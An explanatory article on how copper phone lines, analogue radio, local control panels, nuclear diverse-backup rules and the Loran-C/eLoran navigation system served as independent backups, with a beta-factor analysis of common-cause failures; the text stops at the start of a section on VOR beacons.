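# Retiring Copper Phone Lines, Analogue Radio and Local Control Panels That Served as Independent Backups

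## What made the old systems independent backups

Copper phone lines, analogue radio and hand-operated control panels often kept working when mains power, data networks or software failed. Phone companies, broadcasters and utilities have been removing them since the 1990s. The replacements (phone calls over broadband, digital and online radio, and remotely operated equipment) usually do more and often cost less to run, but they tend to depend on several other things working at once. An independent backup is a second way of doing a job that does not share the power, network, software or site whose failure would stop the first. Few of the old systems were built as independent backups. How well they served as backups anyway depends on details of wiring and power supply, which are easiest to see in the telephone.

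### A corded phone in a power cut

The older phone network, known as the public switched telephone network (PSTN), reaches homes over pairs of copper wires from a local telephone exchange. The wires carry speech along with line power, which is enough current from the exchange to run a corded phone that has no power plug or battery.

At the exchange, rectifiers convert mains electricity into direct current at about 48 volts, which also keeps a bank of batteries charged. The batteries are always connected to the supply, so they take over the load without a break when the mains fails, as the chip maker Analog Devices explains in *Why is 48 VDC the unsung hero of telecom infrastructure*. If the site has a generator, it can then power the rectifiers for as long as someone keeps it fuelled.

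While the phone is on the hook, a switch in the cradle holds the circuit open and no direct current flows. Lifting the receiver closes the circuit. According to *electrical characteristics of telephone lines* (2023), from the newsletter Computers Are Bad, AT&T allowed a total resistance of 2,400 ohms on American lines, at which 48 volts drives 20 milliamps, about the least on which the standard handsets worked acceptably. BT, Britain's largest phone company, specifies a nominal 25 milliamps at 9 volts, or less than a quarter of a watt, in *Pre-Digital Phone Line (PDPL)* (2025). This technical note covers a stopgap service that keeps line power going for some customers.

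The current also carries signals and speech. Equipment at the exchange detects the current and returns a dial tone, within half a second on BT's lines. A rotary dial interrupts the current about ten times a second and the exchange counts the breaks, while a push-button phone sends a pair of tones for each digit (770 and 1,336 hertz for a 5). In the classic microphone, which the US Bureau of Standards described in a 1921 circular, the voice squeezes a small chamber of carbon granules, and their changing resistance makes the current rise and fall with the sound.

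The house supplies no electricity for a call on a copper line. To ring a mechanical bell, the exchange adds an alternating voltage to the line, typically around 90 volts at 20 hertz in the United States. When somebody answers, direct current flows through the closed loop and the exchange stops the ringing.

### What a call over broadband needs

Voice over Internet Protocol (VoIP) carries a phone call as data over a broadband connection. Britain's communications regulator set out the consequence in Ofcom's *Protecting access to emergency organisations when there is a power cut* (2018): without extra measures these calls fail in a power cut, because the broadband equipment in the home runs on mains electricity. The chain goes on well beyond the home, though. From the caller outwards, the items that may need power are:

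- the base of a cordless handset, which plugs into a wall socket;
- the router, which turns speech into data packets or passes them on;
- the fibre terminal, a box that converts between light and electrical signals in homes with fibre to the door;
- the street cabinet, where it contains active electronics;
- the exchange, and the larger sites behind it that route the call.

Few calls depend on all of these. Many full-fibre networks split the light in the street with unpowered optical parts, so their calls don't depend on the cabinet. A home where the last few hundred metres of the line are still copper depends on the cabinet but has no fibre terminal.

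Backup power lasts longer towards the core of the network. In workshop slides, Ofcom (2024) put normal British practice at five days for core sites and three to four hours for cabinets. In its guidance, Ofcom also expects refuellable generators at the larger sites in between, according to Comms Council UK (2026), a trade body. ISPreview, a broadband news site, reported that Ofcom was concerned about the cost of upgrading existing cabinets, and in a letter to a member of parliament, Ofcom (2025) applied its four-hour expectation to newly installed ones.

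Phone equipment in the home may have no backup power. Even a backup battery for a VoIP or fibre phone will not run cordless handsets, home alarms, medical devices or the internet service, according to the Vermont Department of Public Service's *voice services over non powered facilities*, so a handset can be dead even when the battery is charged and the fibre is working. California's utility regulator, the CPUC, found that people with fibre phones often did not know that the service would stop in a power cut unless they had a backup supply.

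### Radio and the switch on the equipment

Analogue radio carries sound or signals as a continuous wave, which a listener can receive with simple equipment. The 1921 circular from the Bureau of Standards describes the essentials, which have changed little. A transmitter feeds a rapidly oscillating current to an antenna, and the voice varies the strength of that current. A second antenna picks up a much weaker copy, and a tuned circuit selects the wanted station and turns the variations back into sound. Reception needs no exchange, router or subscriber account, so a battery set keeps working in a house without mains power or broadband. One transmitter can serve any number of these sets without becoming congested. The transmitter still needs power and a link to the studio. If that link runs over a data network, listeners partly depend on that network too.

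A local control panel is a set of switches and indicators at the equipment itself, which staff can use without a remote control centre. In its simplest form, a switch on the panel closes a circuit to a pump's starter or a breaker's coil, and a lamp lights when a contact on the machine has moved. Running equipment this way, by hand and at the site, is called manual operation. Most large plants now add a layer of operational technology, meaning the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. An operator can bypass failed software if the panel's wires go straight to the equipment, but a panel wired into a programmable controller may look identical and be useless when the software fails. A directly wired panel still needs a local electricity supply, often another battery, and a person who can reach the site and knows what to do.

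### Redundancy, diversity and shared causes

Redundancy means having more than one way to do a job. Diversity means that those ways use different methods or designs, so a flaw in one is less likely to exist in the other. Independence means that the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. Two identical routers plugged into one socket are redundant, but neither diverse nor independent. A broadband phone and a mobile phone are diverse, but they are not independent, because a long power cut can stop both.

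A common-cause failure is one event that disables both a system and its backup. Such events can cancel the benefit of redundancy, according to *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen. The slides credit the nuclear industry with much of the early work and date its first guideline to 1975. Engineers look for what two systems share, such as a design, installer, maintenance routine or environment, and then try to estimate how much of the total failure rate these shared factors cause.

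The simplest way to put a number on it is the beta-factor model. Let q be the share of time for which each of two channels is out of service, and let β (beta) be the fraction of those failures that come from shared causes. The model assumes that a shared cause takes out every channel at once, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software company's help page, sets out. The chance that both are out is then approximately

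βq + ((1 − β)q)²

where the first term covers shared causes and the second covers two separate failures that happen to overlap. Suppose that each channel is out 1% of the time.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Both channels out | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| All, e.g. one power supply that causes every failure | 1% | 88 |

A fairly small overlap in the causes of failure makes the pair's downtime about eleven times longer. In the middle row, shared causes account for 8.8 of the 9.5 hours, so eliminating every separate fault in both channels would save only about 43 minutes a year. When the main channel fails, the chance that the backup is dead too is 1 in 100 if the channels are independent, and roughly 1 in 9 if a tenth of failures are shared.

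The 10% is only an illustration, and real values of β are hard to estimate. The model is also crude, since a storm may well bring down one line and spare the other. Annual averages leave out timing, which matters because nine hours without any phone are far worse during a flood than spread over quiet nights. The model is still useful for assessing a copper line because it focuses on how many of the line's failures would coincide with failures of the mains and the broadband.

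### Where the old independence ran out

Very few blown fuses or single-street power faults also cut off the copper phone line. In a regional blackout, phone service depended on how long the power was out. The Texas Administrative Code requires the main phone companies' exchanges that have no permanent generator to have four hours of battery reserve and a mobile power unit that crews can deliver at short notice. After four hours, phones on those exchanges could depend on crews delivering that unit. California had no such rule for copper service, although most exchanges there kept backup power anyway, according to the CPUC's *Potential Impacts on Telephone Service during De-Energization*. In the model, β for a copper line and the mains starts near zero and rises as the batteries drain.

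Many households had also given up the benefit of power from the exchange without noticing. A cordless phone's base needs mains power even when the exchange is still powering the line, and 68% of British homes with a landline had only cordless phones when Ofcom published its 2018 guidance. Some copper lines also didn't run all the way to an exchange. Computers Are Bad describes suburban lines that end at a kerbside cabinet holding some of the exchange's equipment, and these lines work only while the cabinet has power.

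A copper line's independence also depends on its route. As Computers Are Bad explains, phone cables run either underground or along utility poles, below the electricity lines, and water that seeps into them corrodes the copper. HowStuffWorks' *Why Does the Phone Still Work When the Electricity Goes Out?* is therefore too optimistic in saying that phone wires are almost always buried, safe from ice storms and hurricanes. Fibre often follows the same duct or hangs on the same pole. One falling tree can take down the mains, the copper and the fibre together, and a battery at either end won't keep a severed line working.

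Line power also runs only the phone, and a call needs a working network. On BT's stopgap service, the copper runs to a gateway in the exchange, which passes calls into the same kind of internet-protocol core that carries VoIP. If a gateway loses contact with the server that controls its calls, callers hear an engaged tone, and even two neighbours on the same gateway cannot ring each other. BT describes this as extremely rare, but it shows that a line with an independent power supply can still rely on the wider network for switching.

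### A backup missing from the cost case

Early accounts of line power give reasons for it other than keeping phones working in a power cut. Until about 1891, nearly every telephone had its own battery and a hand-cranked generator for calling the operator. Maintaining them was expensive and, according to the Bureau of Standards, subscribers used the cranks erratically. One big battery at the exchange solved both problems. The American School of Correspondence's textbook *Cyclopedia of Telephony and Telegraphy* (1919) lists a single concentrated source of energy, a simpler phone and automatic signalling as the "reasons for the existence" of the new system, but not service during a power cut. It even describes the old phones, with their own batteries, as preferable for small rural places without reliable electricity to charge an exchange battery.

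Phone companies wanted their exchanges to keep working when mains power failed, and Computers Are Bad counts that among the reasons for the large battery. The benefit to households was a by-product. It became more valuable as more household devices came to need mains power, without anyone having to decide or spend anything.

This history probably explains much of what a cost case leaves out. A cost case compares the expense of the old system with the price of matching the services that the company sells or the law requires. Where working in a power cut was neither sold nor legally required, it had no price and no manager to defend it, but its costs were visible. In its specification for ordinary phone lines, BT (2006) announced lower line currents to make its equipment more energy-efficient. The 2025 service goes further by feeding the line for only half a second at a time, with gaps of about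 a second, when a customer leaves a handset off the hook for too long. The company benefits from the saving every day, while the loss falls on other people during rare power cuts.

Some of those people run their own services over the line. Telecare alarms, which people wear or keep at home to call a monitoring centre, traditionally used a landline. BT also lists emergency phones in lifts, railway crossings, coastguard lines and remote readings from water systems. It notes that many of these users count as critical national infrastructure, meaning assets whose loss could endanger life, essential services or national security. The cost of replacing their equipment is spread across dozens of separate budgets.

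Retiring the old systems might still be the right choice once the lost backup is counted. Ofcom reported that by 2018 the PSTN was already running short of spare parts and of engineers who understood it, and most adults had a mobile phone. Virgin Media O2, a British cable and mobile operator, told Ofcom that backup power at every level of a telecoms network would be prohibitively expensive, and that services in a home without electricity would still fail. But the backup should be counted, because a company cannot weigh a loss that it has not listed. Regulators can force companies to list it. In the United States, a phone company needs federal permission to end a service, a step called discontinuance, and officials can use that process to ask what else the line was doing.

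## Since 1993: nuclear regulators require controls that do not depend on shared software

Nuclear regulators began making companies list this kind of loss in the early 1990s, as reactor designers moved from relays and analogue circuits to computers. A reactor protection system monitors measurements such as pressure and temperature, and shuts the reactor down if they leave their safe range. It has several redundant channels, often four, and typically acts when two of them agree, so one broken part in one channel does little harm. But if all the channels run the same program, they all contain the same mistakes, and the plant condition that exposes a mistake will probably reach them all at once. For that kind of fault, β in the beta-factor model is close to 1, and four channels protect little better than one.

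Engineers had worried about common-cause failures in reactor protection since the mid-1960s, according to *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), a paper by the senior manager of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Software added new ones, such as a processor that locks up silently, a function that nobody meant to include, or a program that runs out of time before finishing its safety checks. The NRC's independent advisers give these examples in *SECY-22-0076, “Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures”* (ACRS, 2022).

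### The four points of 1993

In SECY-93-087, a paper dated 2 April 1993, NRC staff reported a consensus among software experts that safety-critical programs needed a backup that did not use software. The experts reasoned that the reliability of even very carefully written code was hard to quantify. The Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, agreed that it was hard to quantify, and its requirements for new reactors already included hardwired manual controls.

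The staff's draft of June 1992 had called for a backup with no software in it. After comments from industry, reactor vendors and the advisory committee, the staff accepted simple digital equipment too, provided that the same fault would not affect it. One of their aims was to keep designs from becoming more complex. The commissioners, who set the agency's policy, ruled on 21 July 1993 in a staff requirements memorandum. Its four points, in NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*, come to this:

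1. The applicant must assess whether the design has enough diversity and enough successive layers of defence against common-mode failures (roughly, common-cause failures in which redundant parts fail in the same way).
2. The applicant must analyse each such failure alongside each accident in the plant's safety analysis, and demonstrate adequate diversity for every one.
3. If a shared failure could disable a safety function, some diverse means must perform that function or a different one that will serve. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to disable the diverse means.
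4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls for critical safety functions, independent of and diverse from the safety computers.

The commissioners relaxed the staff's version in two ways. They let applicants use best estimates in the analysis, because they regarded these failures as less likely than the events a plant is normally designed for. They also removed the requirement for "safety grade" equipment from the fourth point, although the words still appear in its printed text. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) then gave reviewers a procedure for finding the weak spots.

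### What the fourth point asks for

If a software fault disables the automatic protection, operators must still be able to see the reactor's condition and start the safety systems themselves. The controls must work at "system level", meaning that one command starts a whole function, so operators don't have to open valves and start pumps one at a time. NRC staff listed five functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, sealing the containment building, and keeping that building intact. Together, the controls must be able to bring the plant to hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant is still hot.

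The staff also specified that the manual controls should connect downstream of the last safety component that ran software, so that a command would reach the pumps and valves without passing through the failed program. The commissioners accepted this only as general guidance, to be applied case by case. Thirty years later, Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*, confirmed that the diverse displays and controls do not have to be hardwired. The purpose of the American policy has therefore always been to avoid shared faults, and a sufficiently different second computer can satisfy it.

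The staff wanted these controls in the main control room, not on local panels, because operators would have to act quickly and should not have to leave the room. Actions elsewhere in the plant could count only towards the longer recovery, once an emergency team was in place. This arrangement protects against software faults, but a fire in the control room could still put both sets of controls out of reach.

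### Two computers with one ancestor

The EPR is a large pressurised-water reactor that two French companies, AREVA and EDF, proposed for Britain in the late 2000s. Its main protection system ran on a computer platform called Teleperm XS, with backup protection on a second platform, Siemens's SPPA-T2000. Britain's nuclear inspectors, then part of the Health and Safety Executive, disputed the platforms' diversity in a letter of 16 April 2009, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009). The same company had originally developed both platforms, and they exchanged a great deal of data. Systems of a lower safety class could also send commands to those of a higher class, whereas British practice normally let data flow only outwards from a safety system.

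The manual controls had a similar weakness. None of those in the control room belonged to the highest safety class, and an operator's command to shut down the reactor appeared to travel through a Class 3 system running on SPPA-T2000. A computer failure that required a manual shutdown might therefore also have blocked the command.

The inspectors also doubted the reliability claims. AREVA and EDF claimed that the main system would fail on one demand in 100,000 and the backup on one in 10,000, which multiply to one in a billion. Multiplying is valid only if the failures are independent. If just one in a thousand of the main system's failures also disabled the backup, the combined figure would be about eleven times worse. According to HSE, nuclear standards and guidance normally capped such claims at one in 10,000 for a single system. At Sizewell B, an existing British reactor that pairs a computer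 system with non-computerised hardware, the combined claim for the most frequent faults was one in ten million, a hundred times the failure probability claimed for the EPR's two computer systems.

Finland's regulator, STUK, had first raised the subject in December 2008, and France's, ASN, asked its own questions in October 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. The three regulators published their shared position on 2 November in ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009). They held that a safety system and the control system whose failure it guards against "should not fail together", and that the two were too heavily interconnected in the original EPR design to meet this principle. AREVA replied that nobody had questioned the reactor's actual safety, but it and the prospective operators agreed to change the design.

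The regulators left the choice of remedy open. The design of Finland's Olkiluoto 3 already included a hardwired backup, which British inspectors took as evidence that one was practicable. France's Flamanville 3 was further along, and its solution was to duplicate some safety functions across the two existing computer systems, according to ONR (2024), a review by Britain's current nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation. ONR describes the outcome as similar, but it seems weaker in one respect, because duplicating a function would not help against an error that both systems had inherited.

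### A backup without computers

For Britain, AREVA and EDF added the Non-Computerised Safety System. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* defines its task as coping with the total loss of the computerised controls. It shuts down the reactor automatically and starts some of the emergency systems. It also lets operators bring the plant to a stable state by hand and hold it there until the computers are working again. They use conventional controls and displays in the main control room, where a selector switch changes the displays from normal operation to the backup.

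The system consists of hardwired modules from the UNICORN platform. Each of the plant's four electrical divisions has its own set, physically and electrically separate from the others, and wires carry signals between the sets through isolating devices. Before the four sets vote, a loss of power in an internal signal counts as a call for action. The final outputs, however, need power to operate the breakers and switchgear. Each cabinet therefore has two supplies, one 400-volt AC and one 220-volt DC, and the design calls for an uninterruptible supply in case the plant loses its grid connection. The power distribution modules must also come from a different design organisation from those in the main computer systems.

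The backup is independent of the computers, but not of every sensor and switch in the plant. It receives its measurements through equipment that also processes sensor signals for other control systems, and its commands go to the same breakers and switchgear as the main system's. A computerised gateway reports the backup's status to the normal displays over a one-way link.

Four measures resolved the inspectors' concerns, according to ONR's assessment: this system, lower reliability claims for the computers, one-way links from the protection system, and Class 1 manual controls. HSE closed the issue, as World Nuclear News reported in *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator*.

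The new backup was developed from scratch rather than kept from older equipment. Framatome's *Diversified, non-computerized I&C Solution (aka UNICORN platform)* gives regulators' expectations as the reason for developing the platform. In September 2024, more than fifteen years after the HSE letter, the supplier, TechnicAtome, was still testing the version for Hinkley Point C in Somerset. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2024) describes the platform as a first of a kind. Inspectors were satisfied with the testing arrangements but wanted better checks on test scenarios before trials of the final version began.

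### Cost, complexity and missing evidence

Hinkley Point C's developer, NNB GenCo, announced higher costs and delays in January 2024. It said it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, with 35% more steel and 25% more concrete, and later listed software reliability among the main groups of changes it attributed to ONR. In its review, ONR accepted that the new control system had taken substantial design, testing and approval work, needed more building space and cooling, and proved harder to deliver than EDF and AREVA had estimated. It estimated that the extra concrete for control-system and ventilation changes in the affected buildings was under 2% of the total for the main civil works. ONR concluded that the changes were proportionate, but it was judging its own influence, so that conclusion deserves some caution. However, the developer never argued that the cost was grossly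 disproportionate to the benefit, as British law would have allowed.

The added complexity also spread to the ventilation that keeps the control equipment cool. Once designers had moved some of the ventilation into the highest safety class, it needed diverse controls of its own, so Hinkley is getting a second non-computerised system just for that. But ONR now considers resistance to cyberattack a compelling reason by itself for the hardwired backup, and expects the backup to save some of the effort of protecting the software.

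American objections have centred on upgrades. Shorthill, Chen and Lawrence (2022), in *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, listed possible software common-cause failures and slow licensing among the barriers to digital controls in nuclear plants. The argument is about safety as well as commercial interests, because a demanding rule could keep ageing equipment in service longer. Dorman acknowledges that digital equipment can be more reliable than what it replaces.

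A clean record is limited evidence that such failures are very rare, because a protection system seldom has to act and a software error can stay hidden until an unusual combination of conditions occurs. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000 would take about 30,000 representative demands without a failure. According to Dorman, experience was still insufficient in 2022 for anyone to quantify the probability with confidence. Neither the regulator nor the industry can therefore prove how large the danger is.

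### The 2023 revision

Dorman's paper, SECY-22-0076 of 10 August 2022, proposed letting an applicant assume a pessimistic probability for the software failure in place of the missing number. The applicant would put it into the plant's risk model and calculate how much more likely damage to the reactor core would become. If the increase were small enough, the plant might not need a diverse automatic backup. For the most safety-significant equipment, the staff would still reject a calculation that relied on good design having made the software failure less likely.

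The commissioners approved the proposal, with edits, on 25 May 2023. Applicants can now use best estimates, a risk-informed approach or both, and can rely on preventive measures other than diversity if they justify them. Under the revised third point, an applicant must provide a diverse means only when the failure is significant for risk and the applicant has not shown that other measures deal with it adequately.

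The manual controls were more contentious. The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, wanted the fourth point to also consider risk. Dorman refused, arguing that the point clarified existing regulations and that operators without separate controls could not run critical safety functions by hand if the computers failed. Applicants could already request exemptions. The commissioners went further than their staff and limited the point to "risk-informed" critical safety functions. Their edits, in NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, also let an applicant propose a different approach if the plant design had "a commensurate level of safety". Separate manual controls are still the default in the United States, but an applicant can now argue against them within the policy itself.

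The NRC's commissioners set a deadline of 24 May 2024 for final guidance. The staff drafted a ninth revision of Branch Technical Position 7-19, the document that reviewers use, and the NRC invited public comments. Some commenters complained that its categories of safety significance were confusing and conflicted with industry practice. The staff conceded that they had used terms inconsistently, but refused to limit the guidance to equipment classed as safety-related, because the commissioners' policy covers digital control systems in general. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry body, had already revised its own draft, *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure in High Safety-Significant Safety-Related Digital I&C* (2023), to fit the new policy.

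British practice has changed less. The proposed Rolls-Royce small modular reactor has a hardwired protection system in Class 1 and its other reactor protection system in Class 2. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers this arrangement promising for keeping the two systems independent. At Hinkley Point C, the non-computerised backup is only Class 2.

### Why regulators could insist

Nuclear regulators could demand a backup before anything had gone wrong because companies need their permission to build or run a reactor, whereas households had no comparable power over the companies replacing their phone lines. HSE, for example, told AREVA and EDF that their reactor might not pass the design assessment unless they resolved the control-system issue.

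Responsibility for a nuclear plant is also unusually concentrated. One operator runs the reactor, the computers and the backup on one site, pays for all of them and would lose the plant in a serious accident. The users of a copper line have dozens of separate budgets, and even electricity grids, which also rely on manual operation, spread their equipment over many sites. An expensive duplicate is easier to justify at a nuclear plant because even a small reduction in the chance of a radioactive release can be worth a great deal. British law also favours a safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk.

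Even with these advantages, timing mattered. Britain objected while the design was still under assessment and got a hardwired system. By the time of the joint statement, Flamanville 3's design was too far advanced for France to do the same easily.

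## Since 2010: analogue radio stations closed, kept or rebuilt

The US government owned a backup for satellite navigation, so it did not need to force anyone else to keep one. The backup was Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio stations for ships and aircraft that the Coast Guard had operated since 1957. The Coast Guard switched it off in 2010, against the unanimous advice of an expert panel, and the United States still had no national replacement in December 2026. Britain has since decided to build a modern version, starting from one surviving station in Cumbria.

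### How Loran-C fixed a position

Loran-C stations worked in groups called chains. Each station sent powerful low-frequency pulses at set times, and a ship's receiver measured the difference between the arrival times of pulses from two stations. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so after correcting for the stations' different sending times, a gap of 100 microseconds meant that one station was 30 kilometres further away than the other. All the points that fit this difference form a curve called a hyperbola. A third station gave a second hyperbola, and the ship was where the two crossed. A receiver at a known position needed only one station to get the time.

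Enhanced Loran, or eLoran, keeps Loran's pulses and adds better transmitters and clocks, and a data channel for corrections. Land slows the signal by an amount that varies with the ground, and eLoran's precision depends on knowing that delay, according to *Final Presentation of UK Time Distribution (NAVISP EL3-017)* (ESA NAVISP, 2025), a European Space Agency project note. With corrections, eLoran can place a ship to within 10 to 20 metres at a harbour entrance and give the time to within 50 billionths of a second. These figures come from *Independent Assessment Team (IAT) Summary of Initial Findings on eLoran* (Parkinson, Doherty and colleagues, 2009), the report of the panel that advised the US government.

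GPS satellites broadcast from about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals arrive so weak that a small jammer nearby can drown them out. Loran signals are strong, travel along the ground and use a frequency more than 10,000 times lower. A jammer or solar storm that stops GPS reception is therefore unlikely to stop Loran. In the beta-factor model, β for the pair would be close to zero, provided the Loran stations don't set their clocks by GPS.

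### The closure of 2010

President Obama declared Loran-C obsolete in May 2009, and in October Congress allowed its closure on two conditions. According to *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, on the US government's GPS website, the Coast Guard had to certify that closing the system would not harm maritime safety, and the Department of Homeland Security had to certify that nobody needed the stations as a backup to GPS. Both agencies did so.

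One reason the U.S. Coast Guard gave for ending the signal, in *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010), was that Loran-C had never been intended as a backup for GPS. Line power on copper phone lines was never intended as a backup either, and the original intent has no bearing on how well Loran-C could have done the job. A better reason was that only a small part of the population still used Loran-C, since a backup signal is useless to a ship without a receiver. The Coast Guard expected critical users to switch to other radio aids or change their procedures. Those who needed precise time could use a good oscillator or an atomic clock, with a link to an official time source.

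Most of the 24 Loran-C stations were due to stop at 20:00 UTC on 8 February 2010. Five had to stay on temporarily under agreements with Canada or Russia, according to a U.S. Coast Guard safety alert. Homeland Security was still working out whether critical infrastructure needed a single national backup for precise time, but the Coast Guard argued that this work did not require Loran-C to keep running. In October 2010, with the stations already closing, Congress ordered a study of whether the country needed a national backup for navigation.

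The Department of Transportation had already put the question to a panel in 2006. The panel, led by Bradford Parkinson, the first chief architect of GPS, found that agencies had studied backups only for their own users. Aviation beacons helped aircraft, and buoys and harbour pilots helped ships. The oscillators in phone networks could keep time for a few seconds to some hours, and often performed poorly. The panel concluded that only eLoran could cover all these uses, and recommended finishing the upgrade and keeping the system for 20 years.

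Other studies also favoured eLoran. Consultants working for the office that planned America's future air traffic system gave it the highest overall rating among seven candidates, according to AIN's *JPDO Study Endorses eLoran as Best Satnav Backup* (2007). The government accepted the panel's advice and announced eLoran as the national backup on 8 February 2008. Exactly two years later, it began switching Loran-C off. It withheld the panel's report from the public until 2009, according to GPS World's *Loran Study Finally Unleashed*.

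The panel's cost estimates, which it described as a worst case, were these:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Upgrades already paid for, 1997–2006 | $159 million |
| Finishing eLoran, with four new transmitters | $143 million |
| Dismantling Loran-C instead | $146 million |
| Overdue repairs, mostly in Alaska | $289 million |
| Running the stations with existing staff | $37 million a year |
| Running them with fewer staff | $20 million a year |

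The panel called eLoran free because finishing the system would cost about as much as dismantling it, but this was too generous, since another 20 years of service would only postpone the dismantling. If the government had made all the repairs and cut the staff at once, those 20 years would have cost about $830 million on these figures, or $42 million a year. The official case for closure was also flawed, claiming a saving of $190 million that FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) called dubious because it left out demolition and site cleanup. By the panel's estimate, dismantling would have used up about three-quarters of that saving.

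The sums were small for a national system, and ownership was probably the more serious obstacle. Parkinson and colleagues noted that eLoran offered "much benefit overall" but that no one agency could claim it. The Coast Guard paid for the stations, while many of those who might benefit were phone companies and other businesses that needed the time signal. The panel had also warned that delay would amount to closure, because manufacturers and users would not invest in receivers without a commitment to keep the signal running.

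### A timing law without a timing system

In 2014 Congress restricted the dismantling of the old stations, and in December 2018 it passed the National Timing Resilience and Security Act. The act required the transportation secretary to provide a land-based backup for GPS time, provided Congress funded it. The backup was to be operating within two years and designed to last for 20 years.

In January 2021, a month after the deadline, officials delivered the U.S. Department of Transportation's *National Timing Resilience and Security Act Roadmap to Implementation* (2021) and said it was "not an implementation plan". It drew mostly on a March 2020 demonstration, which Congress had funded with $10 million under an earlier law. Eleven companies showed technologies that could supply position or time without GPS. Six used ground-based radio, two used satellites in low orbit, two sent time through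 optical fibre, and one combined motion sensors, short-range radio and map matching.

The department had also consulted the wireless industry, which knew it depended on GPS. Mobile networks then needed clocks accurate to within 1.5 microseconds, and newer networks would need clocks several times more accurate. The companies said existing technology could do this at a cost. But officials found no clear sign that network operators would pay a subscription for backup time. Each operator would pay its own share, while much of the benefit in an emergency would go to other people.

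In 2022 Congress removed the word "land-based" from the duty, according to a note in the U.S. Code. A satellite service could now meet it, which allows more options but may make the backup less independent. When British officials examined low-orbit satellite systems as a backup, every option relied to some extent on existing satellite navigation.

American policy was still unsettled in late 2026. Inside GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (2026) reports that a House subcommittee heard witnesses from the GPS, broadcasting and ground-based navigation industries on 4 June. In October a defence official mentioned "ground-based GPS" for military bases, without details. Dana Goward, whose Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF) campaigns for a GPS backup, quoted the remark in RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) and argued that any such system must also serve civilians. But he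 accepts that interference has not yet become a huge problem in the United States, which may help explain why Congress has not paid for a backup.

### Britain starts again from one station

France and Norway stopped their Loran transmissions on 31 December 2015. Britain had been developing eLoran from a station at Anthorn in Cumbria, but one station cannot fix a position, so Anthorn continued only as a source of time. Russia, China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia kept Loran services running, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026).

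Jamming around war zones changed the British government's view. Brammer (2026) reported in *Prioritizing PNT*, a set of slides from the government's navigation and timing office, that 97% of Britain's critical national infrastructure depended on satellite navigation services and that a week's disruption would cost £7.4 billion. The office had concluded that Britain had no alternative to deploy if it lost these services. For most infrastructure the critical need was accurate time, and losing position mattered less. The office's planners now assume that satellite navigation could be unavailable for at least 30 days, far longer than an oscillator in a phone network is likely to keep accurate time.

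The UK government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on* announced £155 million for this work in November 2025, including £71 million to begin a national eLoran programme. In *Lord Vallance speech at Royal Institute of Navigation*, the science minister said the money went to ground stations instead of British satellites because eLoran was harder to jam or imitate than GPS and could reach underground and underwater (Vallance, 2025).

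The dates are less firm than the announcements suggest. DSIT's *eLoran Programme* (2025), an early notice to possible suppliers from the responsible ministry, listed a first service at the start of 2028 and the full service in 2030. The main contract was to start in April 2027, but the notice warned that none of this was a commitment. The minister also spoke of a nationwide service by 2030. But a British paper to the International Maritime Organization, reproduced by the shipmasters' federation IFSMA in *eLORAN Alternative to GNSS*, limits the 2030 service to England, Wales and the waters to the south. Scotland, Ireland and the North Sea would follow from 2032.

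Britain plans six fixed eLoran sites, according to RNTF's *UK MOD moving on eLoran*. Its armed forces are developing a separate transportable version for April 2028. That version was still in its assessment phase when ministers announced it in the UK government's *UK armed forces better protected with new jamming proof navigation tech* (2026). RNTF's *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026) reports that France has said it will join the British effort and that Canada's new policy framework names eLoran as an option. The Canadian proposal in that article comes from a manager at Nautel, an RNTF member company.

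A rebuilt system can be more independent than the one it replaces, because its designers know it will serve as a backup. British policy requires new systems to avoid relying on satellite navigation as far as possible. At Anthorn, engineers are changing the timing, control and monitoring to make them fully independent of it. The plan is to send official time to the transmitters through optical fibre. A trial described in Spatial Source's *UK to test alternative to GNSS timing signals* (2026) will also send time to eLoran through a communications satellite. Neither link needs GPS, but a digger can cut a fibre and a severe solar storm can disturb a satellite link, so using both would protect the stations better than either alone. The transmitters also need a lot of electricity, so the 30-day assumption should apply to their generators and fuel as well as to their clocks.

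Even then, ships will need receivers. The British paper asks other countries to help create the technical standards and a requirement to carry the equipment, neither of which exists yet. It cites a survey by the Royal Institute of Navigation in which 212 of 271 respondents had experienced interference with satellite navigation. People who have had trouble are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true proportion may be lower. More surprisingly, 51% reported effects on radar, which should work without satellites. The institute suspects that the radar's software uses satellite positions. If so, radar is no longer a fully independent backup.

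### The beacons that aviation kept

American aviation took a different course with VOR (very high frequency omnidirectional range), a ground beacon that has guided aircraft since the 1940s. Each beacon sends out one signal that is the same in all directions and another whose timing varies with direction. A receiver compares the two signals to work out the aircraft's bearing from the beacon.

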